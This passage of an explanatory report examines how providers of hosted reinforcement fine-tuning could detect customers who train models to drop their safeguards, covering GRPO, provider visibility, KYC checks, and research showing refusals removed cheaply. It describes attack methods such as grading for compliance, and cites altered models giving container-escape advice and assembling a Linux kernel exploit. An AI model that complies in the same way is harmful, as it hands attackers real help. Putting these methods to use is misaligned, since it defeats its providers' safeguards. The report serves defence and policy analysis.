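# Monitoring customers' reinforcement fine-tuning for misuse and removal of safeguards

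## How hosted reinforcement fine-tuning works and who controls each part

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains an existing AI model further, making it more likely to give answers that a grader scores higher. The grader is a program, a model or a rule that gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. Several companies sell RFT as a hosted service, in which the provider hosts the model and runs the training, while the customer supplies the prompts and chooses the grader. A hospital might use such a service to teach a model its billing codes, or a software firm might use one to teach a model its programming conventions.

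Because customers can choose the grader, they can also reward answers that break the provider's safeguards, which are the refusals and limits trained into a model or placed around it. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, used this method to strip a model of its refusals on a commercial service. A provider that wants to notice such a customer is in much the same position as a bank, which mostly cannot see the purpose of the money it handles but is required by law to establish who its customers are and report suspicions to the authorities. An RFT provider can examine the customer, the prompts and grader, the rewards as they come in, the trained model, and what the customer later does with it. How much it can learn from each depends on how the service divides the work between provider and customer.

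### The training cycle

The older and simpler way to customise a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the customer supplies example answers and the model learns to imitate them. RFT needs no example answers. Huang and colleagues divide it into four stages, which repeat many times over:

1. Draw a prompt from the customer's collection.
2. Have the model write several different answers to that one prompt.
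3. Grade each answer, so that each has a reward.
4. Update the model's parameters so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

OpenAI describes the same loop for its own service, which runs until the customer's data is used up or the customer stops the job.

The fourth stage needs a rule for turning rewards into changes. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If the model has written $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

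$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread).

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 times 24?" and the model answers 408, 398, 418 and 408. The grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the update pushes the model towards the correct answers and away from the wrong ones. If all four answers had been correct, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the average, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero in these cases, which software treats as zero.)

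The update itself is close to supervised training. If $\ell_i$ is the ordinary SFT loss on answer $i$, the quantity that training makes small when the model imitates that answer well, then GRPO minimises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\ell_i$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Working systems also limit how far one update can move the model, correct for answers written by a slightly older version of it, and penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Huang and colleagues used terms for such adjustments in their experiments but left them out of the formula for readability.

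An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so a provider can learn little about a customer's aim from the size of the rewards. A rare success also gets a large advantage. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one good answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. This kind of training therefore turns rewarded behavior that the model shows only occasionally into a habit, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model never shows that behavior.

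The other consequence is that harmful text may first appear during training. In SFT the customer has to upload the answers the model should imitate, so the provider can read them before training starts. In RFT the model writes the answers during the job, so a provider that reads only the uploaded file may find questions and no harmful answers. But the model runs on the provider's own computers, where the provider can read the answers as they appear.

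### Where the grader runs

OpenAI and Thinking Machines have divided control of the reinforcement fine-tuning cycle between themselves and their customers in very different ways.

In OpenAI's service, the customer supplies everything at the start: a file of prompts, any reference answers, and a grader in one of a few permitted forms. OpenAI's *Graders* describes five. A string check returns 1 or 0 depending on whether the answer matches or contains a given text. A text similarity grader measures how close the answer is to a reference. A model grader uses another OpenAI model, from a fixed list, to score the answer according to written instructions. A Python grader is a short program written by the customer. A combined grader merges the scores of several others using a formula. In OpenAI's worked example, a fictional company answers questionnaires about its security. A string check tests whether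 the model chose the right label, a model grader scores the explanation, and each counts for half of the reward.

All of these graders run on OpenAI's side. The Python grader is the most flexible, but OpenAI runs it in a sandbox with no network access and limits it to 256 kB of code, two minutes of running time and 2 GB of memory. These restrictions prevent it from consulting an outside server or a model of the customer's own. Model graders leave a fuller record because OpenAI has them return a list of reasoning steps with the score, which gives it a written account of why an answer earned its reward. The service also stores prompts, sampled answers and grader outputs together at each validation step, when it tests the model on held-out prompts during a job.

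Tinker, the service that Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, leaves most of these parts with the customer. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the customer writes a training script and runs it on an ordinary computer. The script includes the loss function and the data or environment (a program that poses tasks to the model and responds to what it does). Thinking Machines runs the large model on its own graphics processors. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) summarizes the customer's side as "Your code, loss, and rewards" and lists four functions through which the script reaches the hosted model. These functions generate answers, compute gradients (the directions in which the parameters should change), apply the change, and save the result. Between those calls, the script does the grading on the customer's machine. The documentation of retrain, a third-party tool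 that can use Tinker, also says that reward scoring stays local and only text generation and gradient updates happen remotely.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, welcomed the design when Tinker launched. VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here* reported his estimate that users keep about 90% of the control over the algorithm and avoid about 90% of the trouble of running the hardware. This is very useful for researchers, but it means that a provider looking for misuse may never receive the grader, the code that best reveals a customer's aim.

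The provider may see even less than Huang and colleagues suppose. Their model of an attack on Tinker assumes that the customer controls the prompts and the grading, while the provider controls the sampling and the update. But Thinking Machines also lets the customer write the loss function and the training loop, and promises to do "the exact computation you specified". If the customer's script calculates the advantages, the provider receives weights derived from the rewards and has to infer the rewards from them. A check that relies on raw rewards would need a service in which the customer sends them to the provider.

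The table lists what each provider can see, according to the two companies' own documentation. It does not show whether anyone reviews this information.

| Part of the job | OpenAI's RFT service | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The whole file, before training | Each prompt, when the script asks for answers |
| Reference answers | Yes, in the uploaded file | Only if the customer sends them |
| Sampled answers | Yes | Yes |
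| Grader | Full code or instructions | No, unless the customer shares it |
| Rewards | Every reward, and for model graders the reasoning | Numbers the script sends, which may be advantages already |
| Update rule | OpenAI's own | The customer's choice, carried out by Thinking Machines |
| Trained model | Yes | Yes, as saved copies |
| Later use | Yes, since use runs through OpenAI's API | Only while the customer runs the model on Tinker |

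Amazon takes a middle approach. In Bedrock, its service for hosted models, the customer can write the grader as a function for AWS Lambda, which runs customers' code on Amazon's computers. Amazon runs the GRPO update itself, according to *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). The customer can thus write almost any grader, as on Tinker, but Amazon controls the training process that receives the rewards. The grader's code is also stored on Amazon's machines, though this does not settle whether anyone at Amazon may read it. AWS promises in *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) that proprietary data "never leaves AWS's secure, governed environment", which covers disclosure to outsiders but leaves open what Amazon itself inspects.

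### The services on offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing all self-serve fine-tuning, including SFT, in stages. On 7 May 2026 it told developers that organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one. From 2 July it also barred new jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason when it published these dates, so the closure does not show that it was responding to misuse. Tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires their base model. For tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that date is 14 January 2027. RFT was always a narrow part of the service, and OpenAI lists only o4-mini as supporting it.

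The same model is still available from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform. As of May 2026, the model table in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists RFT as generally available on o4-mini and in private preview, open only to invited customers, on gpt-5. Foundry also hosts several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, but Microsoft offers only SFT for them.

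Amazon began offering reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock in December 2025 with its own Nova 2 Lite. In February 2026 it added two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, according to *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). To compute rewards for the Nova models, customers can write a Lambda function or use a model on Bedrock as a judge (AWS, *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*).

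Tinker has grown fastest in the meantime. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announcement of 12 December 2025 opened the service to everyone without a waiting list. By October 2026 the range had grown from 14 text-only models to more than 30 models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Thinking Machines added its own models in July. It released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, and offered it for tuning on Tinker the same day. A smaller version followed at the end of the month. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presented the latest model on 20 November, and it is small enough to run on a laptop.

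| Service | Models open to RFT | Grader | Where the trained model goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini, for existing customers until 6 January 2027 | Fixed forms, run by OpenAI | Use through OpenAI's API |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini; gpt-5 in private preview (May 2026) | Model graders | Deployment inside Foundry |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B and others | Lambda function or, for Nova, a model as judge | Deployment through Bedrock's API; download unconfirmed |
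| Tinker | Open-weight models, and Inkling 2 Small before its weights came out | The customer's own code, on the customer's machine | Use on Tinker, or download |

The service whose provider saw the most is therefore closing, while the one whose provider sees the least is open to anyone and adding models. Microsoft and Amazon are exceptions to this pattern.

The last column of the table matters as much as the grader, because a provider that keeps the weights can continue monitoring the model after training and withdraw it if something looks wrong. Tinker lets customers take the weights. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export a trained model for use elsewhere, either as a complete model or as an adapter. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a relatively small number of parameters and trains only those, as SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker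 AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) explains. The adapter contains only these added parameters and needs the base model to work, but anyone can download the base model if it is open-weight. A customer who has both can run the trained model where the provider cannot monitor it.

Even when the weights stay on the provider's servers, someone other than the customer who trained a model may use it. Tinker lets customers publish saved models for other Tinker users to load, and Microsoft lets customers copy saved versions from one subscription to another.

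Since February 2026, SkyRL, a free software project, has run scripts written for Tinker on the user's own graphics processors. Because the base models are open, a customer whom Thinking Machines turned away could run the same script with no provider involved. This limits what any host's checks can achieve, but how much depends on the size of the model. A well-equipped hobbyist can train a model of 20 billion parameters, while one of 975 billion needs a cluster of processors and people who can keep it running, which is the work customers pay Tinker to do. For the largest open models, monitoring by the host is therefore still an obstacle for many would-be misusers.

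The case for monitoring is stronger when the provider lets customers tune a model whose weights it has not released. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and full release. The company concedes that tuning allows worse misuse than an ordinary API does, but argues that the risk stays below that of releasing the weights because "the provider can monitor usage, maintain guardrails, and revoke access". That argument holds only as long as customers cannot download the models they have tuned. The company seems to agree, since when it opened Inkling 2 Small for tuning on 5 November 2026 with the weights still closed, it withheld downloads of tuned versions until the weights' release. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) planned that release for the following week, after external safety testing.

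### Two kinds of misuse, and an accident

A customer who intends harm may use RFT to remove safeguards, by training the model to do things it already knows how to do but its provider trained it to refuse. The customer may also use RFT to build a harmful capability, such as making the model better at breaking into computer systems. A single job can aim at both.

If training only removes refusals, the damage is limited by what the base model could already do. Thinking Machines tested this on its own models before releasing them. It trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then measured their capabilities in weapons-related science and cyberattack. The altered models gave no more help than existing open-weight models already offered. That result is reassuring, but it covers only two models in mid-2026, neither of them at the frontier, and the company expects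 this to change as its models improve. The test also didn't cover customers who train a model in a harmful skill such as cyberattack, since the altered versions were trained only to comply.

Removing a model's refusals and teaching it a skill also leave different traces. Asking a plainly harmful question reveals that a model has lost its refusals. A model that has gained a skill may still refuse such questions, and the prompts that taught it may look like ordinary technical exercises. RFT suits skills with a checkable outcome, such as code that runs or fails, and in computer security those skills serve defence as well as attack. Thinking Machines mentions that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. A provider monitoring that job would have seen a model learning to find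 vulnerabilities. Removing refusals also has legitimate uses, such as Thinking Machines' own test. A check can therefore correctly identify what a training job does to a model but misjudge the customer.

A customer can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Huang and colleagues include this case in their threat model, since prompts or a grader chosen for an ordinary purpose can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect. Such a customer has no reason to hide anything from the provider and would probably welcome a warning. The resulting model is no safer than if the customer had intended the change, and Huang and colleagues hold the provider responsible in either case, because it stores the model and delivers the harmful answers from its own servers. But the provider should respond differently, by helping a careless customer with the grader and removing a malicious customer's access.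 The prompts, rewards and trained model may look much the same in both cases, so the provider has to know something about who the customer is to tell them apart.

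## What harmful training has been shown to do

Researchers have repeatedly used reinforcement learning to make models comply with requests they previously refused, and Huang and colleagues did so through a commercial service. There is much less evidence that such training can give a model a dangerous new skill, and even less evidence linking either result to harm outside a laboratory.

### Removing refusals

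Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that supervised fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's API could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their attack also worked on the open-weight model Llama-2, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites this as evidence that the danger comes with access to fine-tuning, whether or not the weights are public.

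Huang and colleagues got a similar result with RFT on Tinker and put the cost as low as $20. They name Inkling as one model vulnerable to the attack, but their published Tinker scores are for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. A judge model rated gpt-oss-20b's answers to three sets of harmful requests before and after training. The resulting harmful score is a percentage, with higher scores meaning more compliance.

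| Set of harmful requests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training prompts | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |
| Mean of all three | 1.92 | 66.63 |

The average before training in the paper's table, 0.21, mistakenly leaves out the first set. With that set included, the average rises by about 65 points instead of the reported 66.

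The score rose most on the two sets not used in training, so the model had not simply learned to answer the questions it was trained on. The model also explained how to break out of a software container (a sealed-off space where a program runs), although Huang and colleagues found nothing on that subject in their training prompts. Refusal seems to behave like one general habit, so that training against it on one subject weakens it on others.

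This may be why so little training is enough. Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, attacked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using one to five prompts. Within 50 training steps, their harmful scores rose from 0–2 to 7–9 on a ten-point scale. In the example where Cao prints the answers at successive steps, the score was 2 at step 10 and 9 at step 20. A provider therefore has only a few dozen updates to notice such a job and stop it before it succeeds.

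*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed that training on a single prompt removed the safeguards of fifteen models from six families, ranging from 7 to 20 billion parameters. The models stayed about as useful as before on ordinary tasks. In its own account of the study, Microsoft (2026) adds that gpt-oss-20b became more permissive in every category of a safety benchmark, including harms unrelated to the prompt. The number of harmful prompts in a customer's file is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the job will do. Microsoft also cautions that the result does not prove safety training useless, since it does reduce harmful output in many real deployments.

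Larger models may be harder to corrupt, but the evidence for this is weak. On their own computers, Huang and colleagues trained three models from one family, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The harmful scores ended at 37.1, 13.9 and 11.2 respectively, or between 7.0 and 9.5 with their defence, Bait, switched on. They conclude that larger models seem more robust. But only a fifth of the prompts in these runs were harmful, and the rest came from a simple card game. In a separate test, the harmful score rose as they increased the share of harmful prompts. The runs therefore don't show how well the 8-billion-parameter model would resist an attack that used only harmful prompts.

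Harmful training has also overcome the safeguards of much larger models. The gpt-oss-20b model that Huang and colleagues trained on Tinker ended above 50 on every set, and OpenAI's researchers reduced gpt-oss-120b's refusals to close to zero. Results from three small models in one family are too little evidence to outweigh these findings. None of these open-weight models is at the frontier, so the experiments also can't settle how a frontier model would respond.

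### How reinforcement learning compares with supervised fine-tuning

SFT works by imitation, so an attacker who uses it has to write harmful answers or get them from a model that has already lost its safeguards. With reinforcement learning, the attacker doesn't have to supply these answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to keep stable than SFT, so it used to require more expertise, but a hosted service now handles much of the training process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Hosted RFT lowers the skill required but doesn't change the incentive.

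The two methods also differ in how they affect the model's abilities. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Token Buncher* on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the same harmful questions and roughly equal computing time, less than an hour per model on two processors. They ran SFT at three strengths, because a gentle run might spare the model's abilities and a strong one might remove more refusals. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns are harmful scores, here the percentage of answers that a classifier marked as unsafe. The third is accuracy on school mathematics, and the last is accuracy on WMDP-evil, a test that Feng and colleagues made by rewriting specialist questions related to weapons and hacking to make the malicious purpose explicit.

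| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | School mathematics | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 | 5.75 | 89.4 | 15.0 |
| SFT, gentle | 22.75 | 30.03 | 87.6 | 30.4 |
| SFT, medium | 38.25 | 65.50 | 33.2 | 52.1 |
| SFT, strong | 44.00 | 68.05 | 49.4 | 11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.00 | 78.59 | 89.2 | 65.3 |

On this model, the gentle SFT run preserved mathematical ability but left many refusals in place, while the stronger runs removed more refusals but lost about half of that ability. Reinforcement learning removed at least as many refusals as the strongest SFT run, with almost no loss of mathematical ability. This matters for misuse because a model that will answer anything but can no longer reason is of little use for a complicated crime.

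The trade-off was less stark on Ministral-8B, where the gentle SFT run raised the HarmBench score from 21.5 to 42.75 without making the model worse at school mathematics. Reinforcement learning produced a higher score, 56.5.

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a second comparison, on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, that qualifies the first. SFT left the accuracy of the two Qwen models unchanged, at about 88%, but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 78% to 66% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 81% to 67%. Reinforcement learning also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, to 75%. The damage from SFT seems to depend on the model and on how the attacker runs the training, and a careful attacker may avoid most of it.

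SFT was almost as effective as reinforcement learning at removing refusals. Liu and colleagues found that about 96% of answers got the worst possible harmfulness rating after reinforcement learning, compared with about 85% after SFT, averaged over the same models and tests. The difference was partly in how the models answered. The SFT models often kept a disclaimer or avoided a direct answer, while the models trained with reinforcement learning treated a harmful request as a routine question.

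Reinforcement learning does less collateral damage, probably because the model trains on its own writing. SFT trains it to imitate text written by someone else, whose style and habits of reasoning may not suit it. Liu and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each method moved the model's output probabilities from their starting values. On ordinary tasks, the divergence was 0.13 after SFT and 0.02 after reinforcement learning. On harmful requests, it was 0.18 after SFT and 0.03 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove nearly all of a model's refusals while barely changing its output by this overall measure.

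Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the damaged models with safety training, again using reinforcement learning, but failed. A provider that still has the original model can delete the altered copy and start again. The failure matters more once a customer has downloaded the weights or other customers have built on a damaged model.

The comparison gives providers no reason to think that offering SFT is safe. RFT differs in that it needs no harmful answers to train on and more reliably leaves the model capable.

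### What a harmful score measures

Nearly all these figures come from a judge model, and they depend a good deal on which judge the researchers chose. Feng and colleagues used two judges on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained by reinforcement learning. One, a classifier, marked 45% of the model's HarmBench answers as unsafe, up from 7.75% before that training. The other, Llama-3.1-70B, rated harmfulness at an average of 9.0 on a ten-point scale, up from 4.2. Both results point to a large change, but scores from different studies cannot be compared directly, because the same model could score 45 in one paper and 90 in another.

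Cao used the same judge to supply the rewards and produce the final score, as did Huang and colleagues in the experiments they ran on their own computers. A model trained this way may have learned to get high scores from that particular judge, perhaps by exploiting its quirks, so its score may be too high for how harmful it became. Feng and colleagues scored their models with judges not used in training. Liu and colleagues did too, and found strong agreement between their judge and human raters. Both studies also found a loss of refusals, so using the same judge for both purposes can't explain that loss away, though it may have inflated some of the scores.

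The larger difficulty is that a compliance judge can detect whether a model tried to help, while actual harm depends on whether the help was any good. After training, for example, gpt-oss-20b no longer refused the container question. In its written reasoning, it looked for the relevant software, found nothing and settled on "Just give generic instructions". Such an answer can get a high harmful score and still be nearly worthless to an attacker.

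A second demonstration by Huang and colleagues is more worrying. They removed the refusals of Inkling-Small, gave it a coding tool for working on files and running programs, and asked it to exploit a known flaw in the Linux kernel. The original model had refused, but the altered one studied the flaw, ran an existing public program on a copy of the kernel, and produced the sequence of instructions that such an exploit needs. This is real technical work, but the flaw dates from 2022, they present only the code, not a completed break-in, and they leave open whether such a model could find new flaws. The demonstration also depends on skill that Inkling-Small had before it was trained to comply.

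Qwen2.5-7B's score on WMDP-evil rose from 15% to 65% after reinforcement learning. Much of this gain probably came from the model answering questions it could already have answered before training, so it shouldn't be read as a fourfold increase in dangerous knowledge. Testing whether the training also taught the model anything new would require a different kind of experiment.

### Building harmful skills

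Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI used its own training methods to fine-tune the model as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with good technical knowledge, a strong reinforcement learning system and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of the model only to stop refusing. They trained others to be more skilled at biology, with access to a web browser, or at cyberattacks, using the kind of practice challenges found in security contests.

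The first part was easy. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and general ability survived.

In biology, the model improved on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. On long written questions about making biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused them all, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The trained version remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it for that task. It scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on all the others. o3 was then a leading OpenAI model, and its refusals had been removed for the comparison. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the trained version did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5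 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival with access to a browser.

Training the model for cyberattacks barely improved its performance. Its score on professional-level contest challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where it had to string together a whole attack, it never succeeded without hints, and neither did any other model in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT and several ways of giving the model more attempts or choices, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts would be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system.

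Their explanation is that the original model had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Most of its failures, they say, were general mistakes in working as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it hard on those skills, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" risk level in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

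Together, the study and the Tinker attack suggest that removing a model's refusals is much cheaper than adding harmful skill. Removing refusals cost $20, while adding skill took expert staff and a budget of millions, and brought a modest gain in biology and hardly any in cyberattack. Most customers with harmful aims would get more from removing a capable model's refusals than from trying to improve a weak model.

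That conclusion may not last. The study is from August 2025, when, by its own account, the best models were still well below expert attackers. Thinking Machines recounts that by April 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. If general clumsiness limited gpt-oss-120b, a newer model without that weakness might gain much more from the same training. Wallace and colleagues also say they may not have reached the maximum capability possible in 2025, for reasons that include small training sets, simple tools and no practice on real undiscovered flaws.

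Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models in 2026 with reassuring results, but it repeated only the first half of OpenAI's experiment, the removal of refusals. The company published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close its models were to existing open-weight models on this test.

Both companies measured their models against others that anyone could already download, and that baseline changes as new models are released. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding little to the last, could still bring open models to a dangerous level. The comparison also suits open-weight models better than closed ones. If a provider lets customers train a closed model that is stronger than any downloadable one, removing its refusals gives them capabilities they could not get from an open model.

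In a side experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini, the only model OpenAI lists for RFT, the same training against refusals. The trained model scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b on biology tests. A customer who managed the same training through the API would have gained little, at least in biology, over using gpt-oss-120b, which is free to download. No comparable evidence is available for gpt-5, the model in Microsoft's private preview.

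Even these studies do not measure harm directly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes automated tests from human uplift trials, which compare people working on a task with the model to a control group working without it. Such a trial could show whether an altered model makes a novice more dangerous, but the evidence on harmful RFT comes almost entirely from automated tests, many of which use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. The same paper describes misuse evaluation as a whole as methodologically immature.

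Researchers carried out all of these attacks, so the results show what a customer could do but not how often anyone has tried. People outside research do remove safeguards from open-weight models, and Wallace and colleagues cite several published "uncensored" versions. The experiments don't show whether customers have done the same through a hosted RFT service and caused harm with the result.

### Weakening safeguards by accident

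Earlier work on SFT found that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. If ordinary RFT did the same, a provider that tested its customers' models for weakened refusals would keep finding them in the models of customers who had done nothing wrong.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared how Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters responded to harmful requests before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which began selling RFT the following month. The grader in this training checks only whether the answer is right. Across six models trained this way, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. It rose by almost 25 points in two models that other groups had trained by SFT on reasoning problems.

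The average for reinforcement learning makes it look slightly safer than it was. Two of the six models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that refused few harmful requests to begin with and gave harmful answers to 63% of the largest set before any further training. Both became much safer, and they account for all of the average fall in harmful answers. In the other four models, the share of harmful answers rose by about 2 points, based on the results Cho and colleagues list for each. This is a small weakening where they report none, but it is far less than SFT caused. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest set, though it barely changed on the others. The two SFT models trained from the same starting point reached 27.5% and 50.3% on the largest set.

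Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of when to expect damage. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer is safe and 0 if it is not, and let $w$ be the weight that training gives to an answer, which grows with its reward. If training runs to its optimum, the change in the average safety of the model's answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[s]=\frac{\text{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

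where the right-hand side describes the model before training. The covariance, $\text{Cov}(s,w)$, is positive if safe answers tend to earn more than unsafe ones, negative if they earn less, and zero if safety and reward have nothing to do with each other. A grader that checks sums has no opinion on refusals, so the covariance should be near zero and the safeguards should survive. A grader that rewards compliance makes it strongly negative, which is why the deliberate attacks work.

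Many legitimate graders fall somewhere between these. Suppose a firm that only wants a more helpful helpdesk assistant trains it with a grader that gives full marks for a complete answer and none for a refusal. Before training, the model refuses some of the prompts 90% of the time. If training multiplies the odds of an answer by nine, the refusal rate on those prompts drops to 50%.

Cho and colleagues did not test graders of this kind, but their introduction cites studies in which safeguards eroded under reinforcement learning, alone or combined with SFT. Huang and colleagues mention models that became moderately less safe after training on tasks the models had created themselves. How often ordinary customers weaken a model therefore depends on what they reward. An accidental sharp loss of refusals would be surprising in a job graded on mathematics or code, but much less so in one graded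 on helpfulness.

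## Checking who the customer is

Before receiving any data, a provider can ask who the customer is and what the model is for, to tell careless customers from malicious ones. The law requires banks to ask such questions, under a duty called know your customer (KYC). AI providers' checks are mostly voluntary and vary considerably.

### What providers ask for

OpenAI introduced its identity check in April 2025. An organisation had to provide a government identity document from one of its members, and each document could verify only one organisation, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Organisations that passed gained access to advanced models and extra features, including RFT.

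OpenAI has since expanded the check. *API Organization Verification* describes an identity check, a business check, or both, depending on the product. For the identity check, a person photographs an original passport or similar document and, if asked, takes a selfie. For the business check, the organisation gives its legal name, its address, an accurate description of its activities or intended use of OpenAI and, if asked, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these details with official registers and screen the organisation for risk. An organisation that fails verification keeps the access it already had.

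This check probably no longer guards any RFT at OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model the company listed for RFT, and for its tuned versions. Existing customers can start fine-tuning jobs until January 2027, but without o4-mini that is of little use for RFT.

Anthropic asks for similar evidence before it allows some uses of its Claude models, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The company's *Commercial Terms* also require business customers to cooperate with its efforts to verify their identity or how they use the service.

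Wired reported in October 2025 that Thinking Machines was vetting the people it let into Tinker and planned to add automated systems against misuse. When the company opened Tinker to everyone that December, its announcement mentioned neither vetting nor automated checks. Its July 2026 essay on open weights relies on monitoring by the host but doesn't describe how the company monitors Tinker. These documents don't show what replaced the vetting.

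Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids customers from removing a model's safeguards to do something else the policy prohibits, such as creating malicious code. It also makes customers responsible for anyone they allow to use the model. The policy gives the company clear grounds for closing an account, but the company needs other ways to identify malicious customers. The wording seems to allow researchers to remove refusals if they only want to study the result.

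For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages rather than making a single decision at sign-up. People who defend computer systems could query a new model early to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before the company released the weights. The essay's precedent is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. As of July 2026, Thinking Machines had not published its access criteria, so it was unclear what a defender would have to prove.

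Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes a smaller programme, which offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits and invites them, among other things, to test what models can do after training removes their safeguards. Recipients must supply a tax form and other proof of eligibility under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions*. The company therefore knows in advance who some of these researchers are and why their jobs look harmful, so vetting them should prevent some false alarms.

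### What a bank does

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the duties that US law places on banks. A bank first identifies the customer. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who really controls it. One US definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. The bank then checks the names against sanctions lists, rates the risk, and investigates high-risk customers more closely. It monitors the account for as long as the customer keeps it and reports suspicious activity to the government.

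The table sets out how a provider could copy each step for a fine-tuning customer, and what it would lack.

| Bank's step | Counterpart in fine-tuning | Information the provider lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Identity document, selfie, company registration | Who will use the account after sign-up |
| Find the beneficial owner | Name the company's owners, and any client the model is for | Both, unless it asks; OpenAI and Anthropic do not list owners among the details they require |
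| Check sanctions lists | Use the same lists, and export-control lists | Any public list of people barred for misusing AI |
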